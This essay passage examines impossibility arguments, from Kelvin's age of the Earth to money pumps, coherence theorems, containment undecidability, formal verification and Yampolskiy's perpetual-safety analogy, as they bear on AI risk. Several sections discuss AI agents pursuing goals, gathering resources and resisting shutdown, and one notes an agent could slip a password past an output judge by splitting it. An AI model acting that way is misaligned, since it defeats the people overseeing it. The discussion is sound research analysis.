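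In 1903 Pierre Curie and his assistant Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay gives off heat. Ernest Rutherford lectured on radioactivity in 1904 with Kelvin in the audience, and tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the age of the Earth provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat. Many people have believed ever since that Kelvin's mistake was leaving out radioactive heat.

Kelvin had left out a large source of heat. Radioactive decay produces about 20 trillion watts inside the Earth, roughly half of the heat that now escapes. But this heat is produced throughout the mantle, the layer of rock 2,900 kilometres thick that surrounds the Earth's core. In Kelvin's model, only heat from the outermost 100 kilometres or so, about 5 per cent of the mantle, could have reached the surface in 100 million years. If the radioactive material is evenly spread, this outer layer accounts for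 about one fortieth of the heat that escapes, and including it raises Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age from 98 million years to about 103 million. American Scientist reports that a careful calculation with the actual distribution also leaves his estimate almost unchanged.

Kelvin's assumption that the Earth's interior does not flow caused far more of his error than his omission of radioactive heat. Adding radioactive heat changes his estimate of the Earth's age by about 5 per cent, while letting the interior flow multiplies it by more than 20. Geologists now put the age at about 4.5 billion years. Radioactive heat helps explain why the Earth is still so warm, but only because the interior flows and can carry heat up from great depths.

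Neither discovery was an exception to the conservation of energy, and Kelvin's 1862 objection to Lyell's endless chemical cycle still holds. His estimate of the Sun's age was wrong only because it left out a source of energy. His estimates for the Sun and the Earth were both about 100 million years, and their agreement probably made him more confident of each, although they were wrong for different reasons.

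## Agents that cannot be exploited: from money pumps to utility

Kelvin rejected Lyell's chemical cycle because it would have kept returning to its starting state while giving out heat. Economists and philosophers make an argument of the same form about preferences. Suppose an agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a euro to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and 30 euros. A dealer offers it C in exchange for A and a euro, then B for C and a euro, then A for B and a euro. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again and 27 euros. After ten rounds it has A and no money.

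Philosophers call this a money pump. The circle of preferences corresponds to the unbalanced chain. Every swap looks like an improvement, yet each round returns the agent's holdings to their starting arrangement and earns the dealer 3 euros. Stevin inferred from the absurdity of perpetual motion that the two sides of his chain pull equally. Similarly, if nobody can exploit an agent in this way, its preferences contain no circle.

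However, the two premises differ in strength. A chain that gained speed on every circuit would break a law of nature, but an agent can lose 3 euros on every circuit without breaking one. Anyone who applies the argument to AI agents therefore has to explain why those agents would avoid the loss.

### From no circles to a ranking

If an agent has a finite number of options and no circles of preference, we can number the options so that whenever it prefers one to another, the preferred option has the higher number. There must be an option that it doesn't prefer to any other. Otherwise we could keep stepping from each option to a worse one, and because the options are finite, we would eventually return to an earlier one, which would make a circle. We give that bottom option the number 1, set it aside, and number the rest the same way, starting from 2.

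John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applies this method in *Why Subagents?* to an agent choosing pizza. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone, but between pepperoni and mushrooms it keeps whichever it has. Plain cheese gets 1 and the pizza with both toppings gets 4. Pepperoni can get 2 and mushroom 3, or the other way round. Both assignments are consistent with all the agent's preferences, but each also ranks one of the single toppings above the other, and the agent has no such preference.

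For the numbers to match the preferences exactly, the agent must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options X and Y, it likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.

These two are enough for any finite list of options, and neither follows from the money pump as described so far. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) points out that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference. It leaves out, for example, an agent that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C.

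A ranking fixes only an order, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 represent it as well as 5, 70, 71. Heights carry more information, because the difference between two heights determines how much work a given weight can do in falling. Differences in preference also become meaningful if the agent can pay different amounts. Suppose it values the change from C to B at 3 euros and the change from B to A at 2, and will buy or sell at those prices. If it valued the change from C to A at only 4 euros, a dealer could sell it the two small changes for 5 euros, buy back the large one for 4, and gain a euro. If it valued the large change at 6, the dealer could sell it that change, buy back the two small ones for 5, and again gain a euro. The dealer gains nothing only if the agent values the large change at 5. We can then give C the value 0, B the value 3 and A the value 5, and the agent's price for any swap is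 the difference between two values.

This is the two-route argument for reversible changes, with euros in place of foot-pounds, and it shows that the values form a potential. The argument assumes that the agent buys and sells at the same price. Many people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. An agent might pay at most 3 euros to turn C into B but demand 8 to turn B back into C. No dealer can profit by trading it from C to B and back, but no single difference in value between B and C accounts for both prices. The agent therefore has no potential, like the crate on the rough floor. Completeness plays roughly the same role for preferences as reversibility does for work, and much of the dispute about AI agents is over whether their preferences will be complete.

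### Adding chance

Most choices have uncertain results, and a ranking of sure outcomes does not settle how an agent should choose between gambles. Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. John von Neumann, whose proof about hidden variables caused so much argument, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s exactly when an agent's preferences fit this rule. They must be complete and transitive over all gambles, or "lotteries", and must satisfy two more axioms:

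- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents its preferences.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose it likes melons best and apples least, with oranges between. We set the utility of a melon at 1 and that of an apple at 0. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between a melon and an apple exactly as good as an orange. If that gamble gives a 40 per cent chance of the melon, the orange has a utility of 0.4. An even chance of a melon or an orange then has an expected utility of 0.7, and by independence the agent must find it exactly as good as a 70 per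 cent chance of a melon and otherwise an apple. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

A money pump can also exploit an agent that violates independence. Suppose the agent prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris, but prefers a ticket with an even chance of Paris to a ticket with an even chance of Rome. It holds the Rome ticket and pays a euro to swap it for the Paris one. If the new ticket loses, the agent is a euro poorer. If it wins, the agent pays another euro to swap Paris for Rome and is 2 euros poorer. In both cases, it would have done better to keep the first ticket.

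Continuity is harder to support with a money pump. An agent might care more about the slightest reduction in its risk of death than about any amount of money. It would hand over its last euro for a one in a billion reduction, but nobody would have exploited it, because it would get something it values more in every trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which examines all four axioms, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims compelling money pumps for the first three and only something close to one for continuity. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* mentions a similar result by Stuart Armstrong, in which immunity to a generalised money pump is equivalent to all the axioms except continuity.

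### The inference to capable AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave one of the best-known versions of the argument about AI in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His version has no dealer. A hospital administrator called Robert wants only to save as many lives as he can with $100 million. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million, a dialysis machine that saves 3 people costs $100,000, and training for nurses that saves 100 people costs $10,000. If Robert pays for the transplant and refuses the other two, he saves one person for $1 million when he could have saved 103 for $110,000.

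If nobody can find such an improvement in his spending, his choices fit some fixed price for a life. He might accept every option that saves lives for less than $500,000 each, unless it is too large for his remaining budget, and refuse every option that costs more per life. He need not have any price in mind, and if nothing on offer costs between $500,000 and $600,000 a life, his choices fit $510,000 as well as $590,000. Yudkowsky claims that an agent without consistent rates of exchange between the things it wants must be giving up some of them and getting nothing in return.

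He applied this to machines, with the caveat that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if people cannot see a powerful AI wasting anything, it will look to them like an agent with consistent preferences.

The argument does not determine what the agent wants. Three pizza toppings can be consistently ranked in six ways, and an agent with any of these rankings cannot be money-pumped. The question therefore suits an impossibility argument, which can establish a balance but not the mechanism behind it. Many writers on AI risk have gone further. They infer that capable agents will maximise expected utility, and then that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

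### Can a clever agent see it coming?

A money pump works only if the agent makes the trades. A capable agent might foresee where they lead and so avoid the standard pump without changing its preferences. In the three-step pump at the start of this section, the agent knows that once it holds B it will pay to get A back. Accepting B would therefore leave it with A and less money, which is worse than keeping C. So it makes the first swap, refuses the second, and ends with C, which it prefers to A.

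Gustafsson answers with a pump in which the agent pays at the beginning. The agent holds A and knows all the offers in advance. The dealer makes up to three, and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay a euro and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

An agent that refuses all three offers keeps A without paying. But it knows that it would accept the third offer, since it prefers C to A. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer it is choosing between B and A less a euro. If it prefers A to B by more than a euro, it pays to keep what it already had, despite using perfect foresight. Gustafsson shows how to extend the series until the agent pays over a million dollars.

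This pump makes the argument against circular preferences much stronger, because it works even if the dealer hides nothing and the agent makes no mistakes. But it assumes what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. An agent that could bind itself at the start to refuse all three offers would avoid being exploited. To carry out that plan, though, it would have to act against its own preference at the third offer, keeping A while preferring C.

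### Agents that lack a preference

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the argument on completeness. He points out that the theorems people cite do not state that an agent must maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how to inflict a sure loss on somebody with inconsistent probabilities, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are worse than others whatever happens, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

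Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent offered two things must end up with one of them, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness. An agent's refusal to trade is therefore weak evidence that it values two things equally, just as a chain at rest on a rough slope is weak evidence that its two sides pull equally.

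The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps in 1997. The agent can take the egg or go on to a second choice, between the album and the egg less a dollar. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may go on. It also has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so it may then take the egg less a dollar. This is strictly worse than the egg it could have taken at the first choice.

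The agent may take this loss, but nothing in its preferences requires it to. To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows the rule and has turned down the egg will take the album. He also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can foresee its own choices. Suppose it turned down A and now faces B and C, and that B is worse than A, so the rule requires C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent with foresight would not have turned A down.

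Gustafsson replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that an agent at the second choice has no reason to rule out the cheaper egg, because the better egg is no longer available and the cheaper one is not worse than any remaining option. This argument again relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which he defends in part of his book. The principle is quite appealing as a claim about rationality, since options that are no longer available usually don't matter to what one should choose now.

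Thornley needs less than this for his conclusion about AI, which concerns what advanced systems will do. A system that remembers its refusals can easily follow his rule. Circular preferences meet the last of the five conditions, that the excluded event really would happen, at least for agents that look only ahead. Preferential gaps don't meet it, because an agent with gaps can avoid every loss of this kind without giving up any preference. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) likewise concludes that the arguments philosophers use to show that gaps exist need not show a problem for rational choice. Whether gaps make an agent exploitable matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off.

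### Committees and markets

Wentworth had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. An agent with consistent but incomplete preferences, he argued, behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. In the pizza example, one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee accepts any change that pleases one without harming the other and rejects all others. Nobody can money-pump it, because no trade it accepts leaves any member worse off, but no single utility function describes it.

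His most striking example is a financial market. Traders quickly remove any chance of easy profit, so a market is about as hard to exploit as anything we know. But its behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which in turn depends on the path prices took to their present level. Two markets with the same prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer. A market's full state includes more than its prices, just as the full state of Faraday's apparatus included the battery as well as the magnet's position.

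A committee with vetoes may still miss opportunities. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one of the two speakers concedes that "you can't pump money out" is too weak to yield a utility function. The agent must also not pass up free money. This stronger premise is further from Stevin's, which excluded only a gain from nothing.

Wentworth later took up the stronger premise in *Why Not Subagents?*, where he argued that the members of such a committee have reason to bargain away their vetoes. Suppose one of two offers will arrive tomorrow, with equal chances. One would give the first member 5 units of what it wants and leave the second 1 unit worse off, and the other would do the reverse. Under the veto rule, the committee refuses both. If the members agree today to accept whichever comes, each gains 2 units on average. A committee that makes enough of these bargains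 behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its preferences no longer have gaps.

The bargain works only if the members can hold each other to it, because later one of them will want to back out. So the argument gives a reason why incomplete preferences might be unstable in an agent that can rewrite itself or make binding plans. It doesn't show that every capable agent will do so.

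### Does every behaviour fit?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that the conclusion is too weak to worry about. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he shows how to write a utility function for any behaviour. Given everything that has happened to an agent so far, the function assigns utility 1 to the action the agent will take next and 0 to every other action, so the agent maximises its utility at every step. This works for a robot that only twitches as well as for a brilliant planner, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit the robot, which has no evident preferences. The fact that an agent maximises some utility function is therefore no reason to expect it to seize resources.

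Shah's construction works because it assigns utilities to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. The agent that paid 3 euros to go round in a circle may have wanted to do that. Unlike the chain, it never came back to its starting state, because its history now includes those trades. In physics, gains and losses are amounts of heat and work, which are the same for everyone who measures them, whereas what counts as a loss to an agent depends on what the agent cares about.

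Gustafsson meets the same difficulty when a critic suggests that "A less a euro" differs from "A less a euro, when I could have kept A for nothing". If we may always split outcomes this finely, no series of choices is irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That helps a philosopher judge preferences, but someone predicting a machine's behaviour still has to find out which differences affect its choices.

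The claim again rules out some behaviour if the agent cares only about its final state. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers such an agent moving from state to state in a world without chance. Suppose that from one starting point it steers to A when it could have reached B, and from another it steers to B when it could have reached A. No strict ranking of final states explains both choices, so the theory rules out this behaviour, and an observer could look for it.

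The argument then depends on the premise that AI systems will care mainly about results. One reason to accept it is that developers often train agents by scoring what they achieve, and an agent that wastes time or money going in circles will tend to score lower. But developers also train systems to behave in certain ways while pursuing results. An assistant that refuses to forge a signature, even when the forgery would finish its task, cares about something besides the final state. The argument from exploitation cannot establish how much such concerns will matter.

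Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that the arguments do not logically entail goals, but thinks they describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that notices its inconsistencies make it lose some of what it wants has a reason to remove them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also concludes that the simple inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, though he thinks the way it fails helps us see how to model advanced AI.

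There is now some mathematical support for a pressure of this general kind. A language model can choose its moves by imitating successful records of behaviour. But those records show how well an early move worked when someone else made the later ones, and the model will make the later ones differently. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, call this mismatch incoherence and prove that retraining such a model on its own actions reduces it and improves the results. This kind of incoherence is not a circle of preferences, so the proof supports Grace's idea only by analogy.

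### Measuring the preferences of language models

Evidence that AI systems have consistent preferences has only recently begun to appear. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected some of it for *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asks whether language models have consistent values or merely repeat opinions from their training data.

They wrote short descriptions of about 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and asked models which of two they preferred. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. Then they fitted a statistical model from the psychology of judgement, in which each outcome has an average utility and some random spread. If two averages differ by one standard deviation of the combined spread, the outcome with the higher average should win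 about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models gave more decisive answers, and a single scale of utility fitted their answers better. Circles became rare, appearing in fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes in the largest models. Random answers would produce circles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as the expected utility property requires. Some of the implied rates of exchange were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered as if it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

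These numbers are evidence for the first two axioms in a weak form, and they make it harder to dismiss the models' answers as noise. But one of the test's limits bears directly on the argument with Thornley. The models had to choose, so a preferential gap could not show up. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, its score averages to one half across the two orders, and the fitted scale records indifference. The model may be indifferent, but it would get the same score if it had a preferential gap or ignored the question.

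The answers also may not show how a model would act. A model trained on text by people with fairly consistent opinions could rank outcomes consistently without acting on that ranking as an agent. A money pump needs actual trades in which the agent can lose something. A better test would give an agent a budget and a long task, offer it a circle of swaps along the way, and record whether it pays. To look for gaps in its preferences, the experimenter could add a small sum to one of two options that the agent chooses equally often. If the agent is indifferent, the extra money should settle the choice. If it goes on choosing as before, it probably has a gap.

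## Theorems about every possible AI program

A money pump works only on an agent that makes the trades and cares about the loss. Some results from the theory of computation apply more widely, to every program anyone could write. The best known is about whether a program ever stops.

### The halting problem

A program that adds up a column of figures stops at the end of the column, and one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a number below zero never stops. For other programs, it is harder to tell. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test each even number from 4 up and stop at the first that isn't such a sum, so it stops if and only if the conjecture is false. Running it is not enough to find out whether it stops, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later.

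In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose there were a checker H that always did this correctly. We could then write a program C that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, C runs for ever, and if H outputs no, C stops. When C is given its own text, it runs for ever if H outputs that C will stop, and it stops if H outputs that C will run for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

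Like Stevin, Turing assumed the opposite of what he wanted to prove and derived something impossible, though in Turing's case the impossibility was a logical contradiction.

### From stopping to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's result to AI systems far more intelligent than any human. They imagined a containment program that examines an AI program and its input, blocks the run if it would harm people, and allows it otherwise. This program has to decide, for any program and input, whether harm will follow. They proved that nothing can do so, as follows:

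1. Take any program T and input I, and seal T off so that it cannot affect the outside world.
2. Write a second program that runs T on I and, when T has finished, does something harmful, such as opening the gates of a dam.
3. Ask the harm checker about the second program. It harms people if and only if T stops.

A harm checker that worked for every program could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do. The proof does not depend on anything specific to harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and his co-authors add that, for the same reason, we may not be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

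### What the theorem covers

For every checker, there is some program and input that it gets wrong, but no single program and input makes every checker wrong. The answer for one program with one input is either yes or no, so either a checker that always answers yes or one that always answers no gets that case right. We may not know which, but somebody may find out by studying the program.

Alfonseca and colleagues make this distinction in a box of definitions, but headlines tend to lose it. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, correctly explains that no single algorithm can do the job, but its title makes a claim about every machine.

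The paper's own example of a hard problem shows the difference. Turing's proof uses a simple imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. The "busy beaver" of a given size is the machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure can identify it for every size. When the paper appeared, the answer was known only for machines with up to four states. For five states, the best candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about 40 other machines would run for ever. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the old candidate. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger machines will need ever more complicated proofs. That is a fair reason to expect trouble with large AI programs, but it concerns difficulty, which the theorem does not measure.

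The theorem does apply to a single program in one case, when that program can run any program it receives as input and can also do harm afterwards. Deciding which of its inputs are dangerous is then as hard as the general problem. The paper therefore assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms people.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), questions that assumption. Engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate. CSER compares the theorem to the result that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, even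 though people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem.

The reply has become a little weaker since 2021, because AI agents now write and run their own code. But an engineer can still separate the two abilities that the proof combines, by letting an agent run any program it likes on a sealed computer with no connection to the dam. No general method can predict which of those programs will stop, but it is easy to show that none of them opens the gates. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* overlooks this kind of case when it argues from Turing's theorem, and from Kurt Gödel's on the limits of formal proof, that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable.

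The theorem also applies only to a checker that never makes either kind of mistake. A cautious checker could allow a program to run only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless. If its proofs were sound, it would never let a harmful program through, but it would block some harmless ones. The paper concludes that in the best case we must accept a small rate of error. We can choose to make all the errors false alarms. How many useful programs this would block depends on the programs and the checker.

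### Building programs that people can check

Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that restricted classes of program could help, because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. The language doesn't rule out restricted programs, since people write very simple programs in such languages every day. The input is the stronger objection, because nobody can list every situation an AI might meet.

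*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from parts with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. The main example is halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a hundred layers always halts. The design guarantees this, so no general halting checker is needed.

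If the network always finishes, we can add a second program, the judge, that checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a fixed safe reply instead. Everything that comes out then satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the network.

The guarantee no longer holds when the network runs in a loop. A language model normally stops when it produces an end marker, and developers also set a maximum length in case it never does. An agent calls the model repeatedly, so it may run forever even though each call finishes. Melo and his co-authors therefore want a counter or something similar that forces the entire agent to stop. Even then, the judge has to check the outputs together, because an agent could otherwise get a password past it by sending half in one message and half in the next.

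They also claim that guaranteed halting makes every other property decidable, which is true only if the number of possible inputs is limited. Consider a program that takes a number k, runs T for k steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. The program always finishes, but some k leads to harm if and only if T stops, so a general method for detecting whether any k leads to harm would solve the halting problem. With inputs of fixed length, we could in principle try them all, but for inputs of only 100 bits that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests a second.

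The filter avoids this calculation because it checks only the output it is given. The hard part is left to the judge, which has to embody a correct account of what people want, as Melo and his co-authors point out. They also note that the same construction could produce a provably misaligned machine.

### What the proofs about software cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification and having a second program check each step. It used to be too expensive for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports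 that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used code by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes.

Fuzz tests run through small programs called entry points, each of which passes its input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of these 239 programs, once compiled, will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. No amount of testing could show this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 100 million digits.

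The work does not contradict Turing or Rice, since a successful proof for each of 239 programs is not a method that works for all programs. In some cases Claude found a bug that made the property false, and it fixed the code before proving the property. An engineer can rewrite a program until a proof is possible, whereas the harm checker in the theorem must give a verdict on whatever program it receives.

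The proofs do not cover other ways of calling the libraries, larger inputs, or several threads running at once. They also rest on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, and most computers do not use RISC-V chips. Proofs for the much more common x86 processors are harder because x86 instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof that covers a complete x86 program of one common type running on Linux.

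A program can also meet its specification and still be wrong. For example, a library that never crashes might decode every picture upside down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that AI can write the proofs, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but does not feel much more confident in a system when he hears it has been verified, because people mean many different things by "verified".

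This gap is wider for AI. A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers learned in training. Somebody might prove that the program never crashes and still learn nothing about the model's advice, because that depends on the numbers. And nobody has defined harmless advice precisely enough to begin a proof about it.

The containment theorem meets all five conditions if the question is whether a perfect universal checker is possible. It has been proved, sealing T off accounts for every way T could affect the world, and a harm checker would solve the halting problem. Questions about a particular AI are usually outside the theorem's scope, and it doesn't give the rate at which a good checker will be wrong.

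### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety device

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared lasting AI safety with perpetual motion in 2024 remarks quoted in the essay *designing for perpetual control*. He said that an AI system, unlike fixed software, keeps learning and rewriting its code. "It's a perpetual motion problem we're trying to solve." Physics rules out a perpetual motion device, yet computer scientists hope for a "perpetual safety device" that would guarantee that every new version is as safe as the last.

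This is a comparison, and he did not present it as a proof. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

Y1. An advanced AI system will keep changing itself indefinitely.

Y2. It stays safe only if every change leaves it safe.

Y3. To guarantee this, some device must ensure the safety of every new version, without end.

Y4. No such device can exist.

The conclusion is that nobody can guarantee lasting safety. Y1 could be false if people choose to build systems that stop changing, but they have strong incentives to build ones that learn. Y2 is nearly true by definition if a single failure is bad enough. The argument depends on Y4, and the impossibility of perpetual motion does not support Y4, because it is a fact about energy.

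The containment theorem does not supply what Y4 needs, because the device only has to deal with the versions one system produces, and it can refuse any change it cannot analyze. For example, a system could keep its old code whenever it fails to find a proof that the new code is safe.

The best argument for Y4 is that small risks add up. Suppose each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the system unsafe. After 10,000 changes, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 37 per cent, and after 50,000 it is below 1 per cent. Over an unlimited number of changes, failure is certain. The essay adds that only a tiny fraction of the changes such a machine could survive may be safe. If so, a system that drifts without guidance will almost certainly leave the safe region, as heat spreads out when nothing keeps it in place.

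The arithmetic assumes that the risk per change never falls. If the first change carries a risk of 1 per cent and each later change carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. Lasting safety is therefore possible if the risk falls fast enough, which depends on the design and the people in charge of it.

Endless change does not in itself rule out a proof either. A program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will produce new numbers forever, and a two-line proof shows that all of them are even. Similarly, if the first version of an AI is safe and every version installs a successor only with a correct proof that the successor is safe, then every version is safe. The difficulty, as in all software verification, is that the proof covers only what the specification describes.

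The comparison with physics also fails because physics rules out only machines that produce work with no outside supply. A safety device does not have to produce anything, and people can keep supplying it with computing power, tests and attention, just as they keep a refrigerator cold by supplying it with electricity.

*AI Alignment is the 21st Century's Version of Perpetual Motion* uses the comparison differently. It points out that inventors made their machines more efficient for centuries, but this progress did not show that perpetual motion was within reach. This is a good warning against treating better safety tests as evidence that a full guarantee is coming. To show that a guarantee is impossible, the argument would also need a law that sets a limit, as the conservation of energy does for machines, and nobody has found such a law for safety.

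A commenter on *designing for perpetual control* objects that humanity is also a machine that keeps learning, so the same reasoning applies to us. Yampolskiy could accept that, since nobody has guaranteed our safety either. The commenter also asks who is supposed to be in control, and thinks humans cannot stay in control of much more intelligent systems. A world of AI systems that keeps itself in order is a different goal, and an argument against human control does not automatically count against it.

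Yampolskiy's published position is more careful than the comparison. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) observes that nobody has formally established that people can control advanced AI, and collects evidence from several fields that full control is impossible. The first point is correct and puts a burden on developers, but the lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove that it is impossible.

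As it stands, the comparison clearly meets none of the five conditions. It has no established principle about safety whose scope could be checked. It leaves out what people can supply from outside, and the answer depends on how fast the risk falls. Supposing that an AI stays safe also doesn't lead to anything impossible. Y4 may still be true, but it needs its own evidence.

### What capable agents have to learn

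A theorem about all agents can also give a positive result. Some researchers had hoped that an agent could become good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its surroundings work, because accurate models of the real world are hard to learn. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that an agent good enough at long tasks must have learned a model of its surroundings, whatever its design.

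By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. Let P be the true probability of one such step, for example that pressing a button opens a door. A goal can be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem states that anyone who knows how the agent acts for each goal can work out an estimate of P with an error of at most

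√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the door opens on 70 per cent of presses and the agent is perfect, sequences of 43 steps are enough to reduce the error to 0.1, and sequences of about 4,200 steps are enough to reduce it to 0.01. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent needs about twice as many steps for the same accuracy.

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to estimate how often the door opens and gives the agent this goal: either turn left and then have the door open at most five times in ten presses, or turn right and have it open more than five times. The agent's first turn shows which half it has chosen. More than five openings has a probability of 85 per cent, so a perfect agent turns right. The observer then raises the limit. At six, the agent still turns right, because more than six openings has a probability of 65 per cent.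 At seven, it turns left, because more than seven has a probability of only 38 per cent. Since the agent switches at seven out of ten, the observer estimates that the door opens with probability 0.7 on each press.

The observer uses the agent like a balance, adding weight to one side until it tips. Longer series of presses give finer estimates. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two halves are almost equally likely, which makes the point where it switches less clear. The observer never looks inside the agent or asks it for a probability, so the method works the same way for a neural network and a table of rules.

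This result differs from the arguments about consistent preferences, which show that an agent behaves as if it had certain beliefs and values. Richens and his co-authors note that these arguments can assign a world model even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem recovers the probabilities of the agent's actual surroundings, because it assumes the agent succeeds in them.

The paper proves that nothing can be learned about the individual probabilities of outcomes from agents that are perfect only at immediate goals, so long goals are essential. For example, if two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp, an agent that only has to light it at once can press either one, and that choice is optimal whether the buttons work 1% or 99% of the time.

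Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method on a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions of the theorem. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but a world of 20 states has at most 2,000 probabilities, and Richens and colleagues leave making the method practical for larger worlds to future work. They hope that people could then extract a capable agent's model and use it to check whether its plans are safe.

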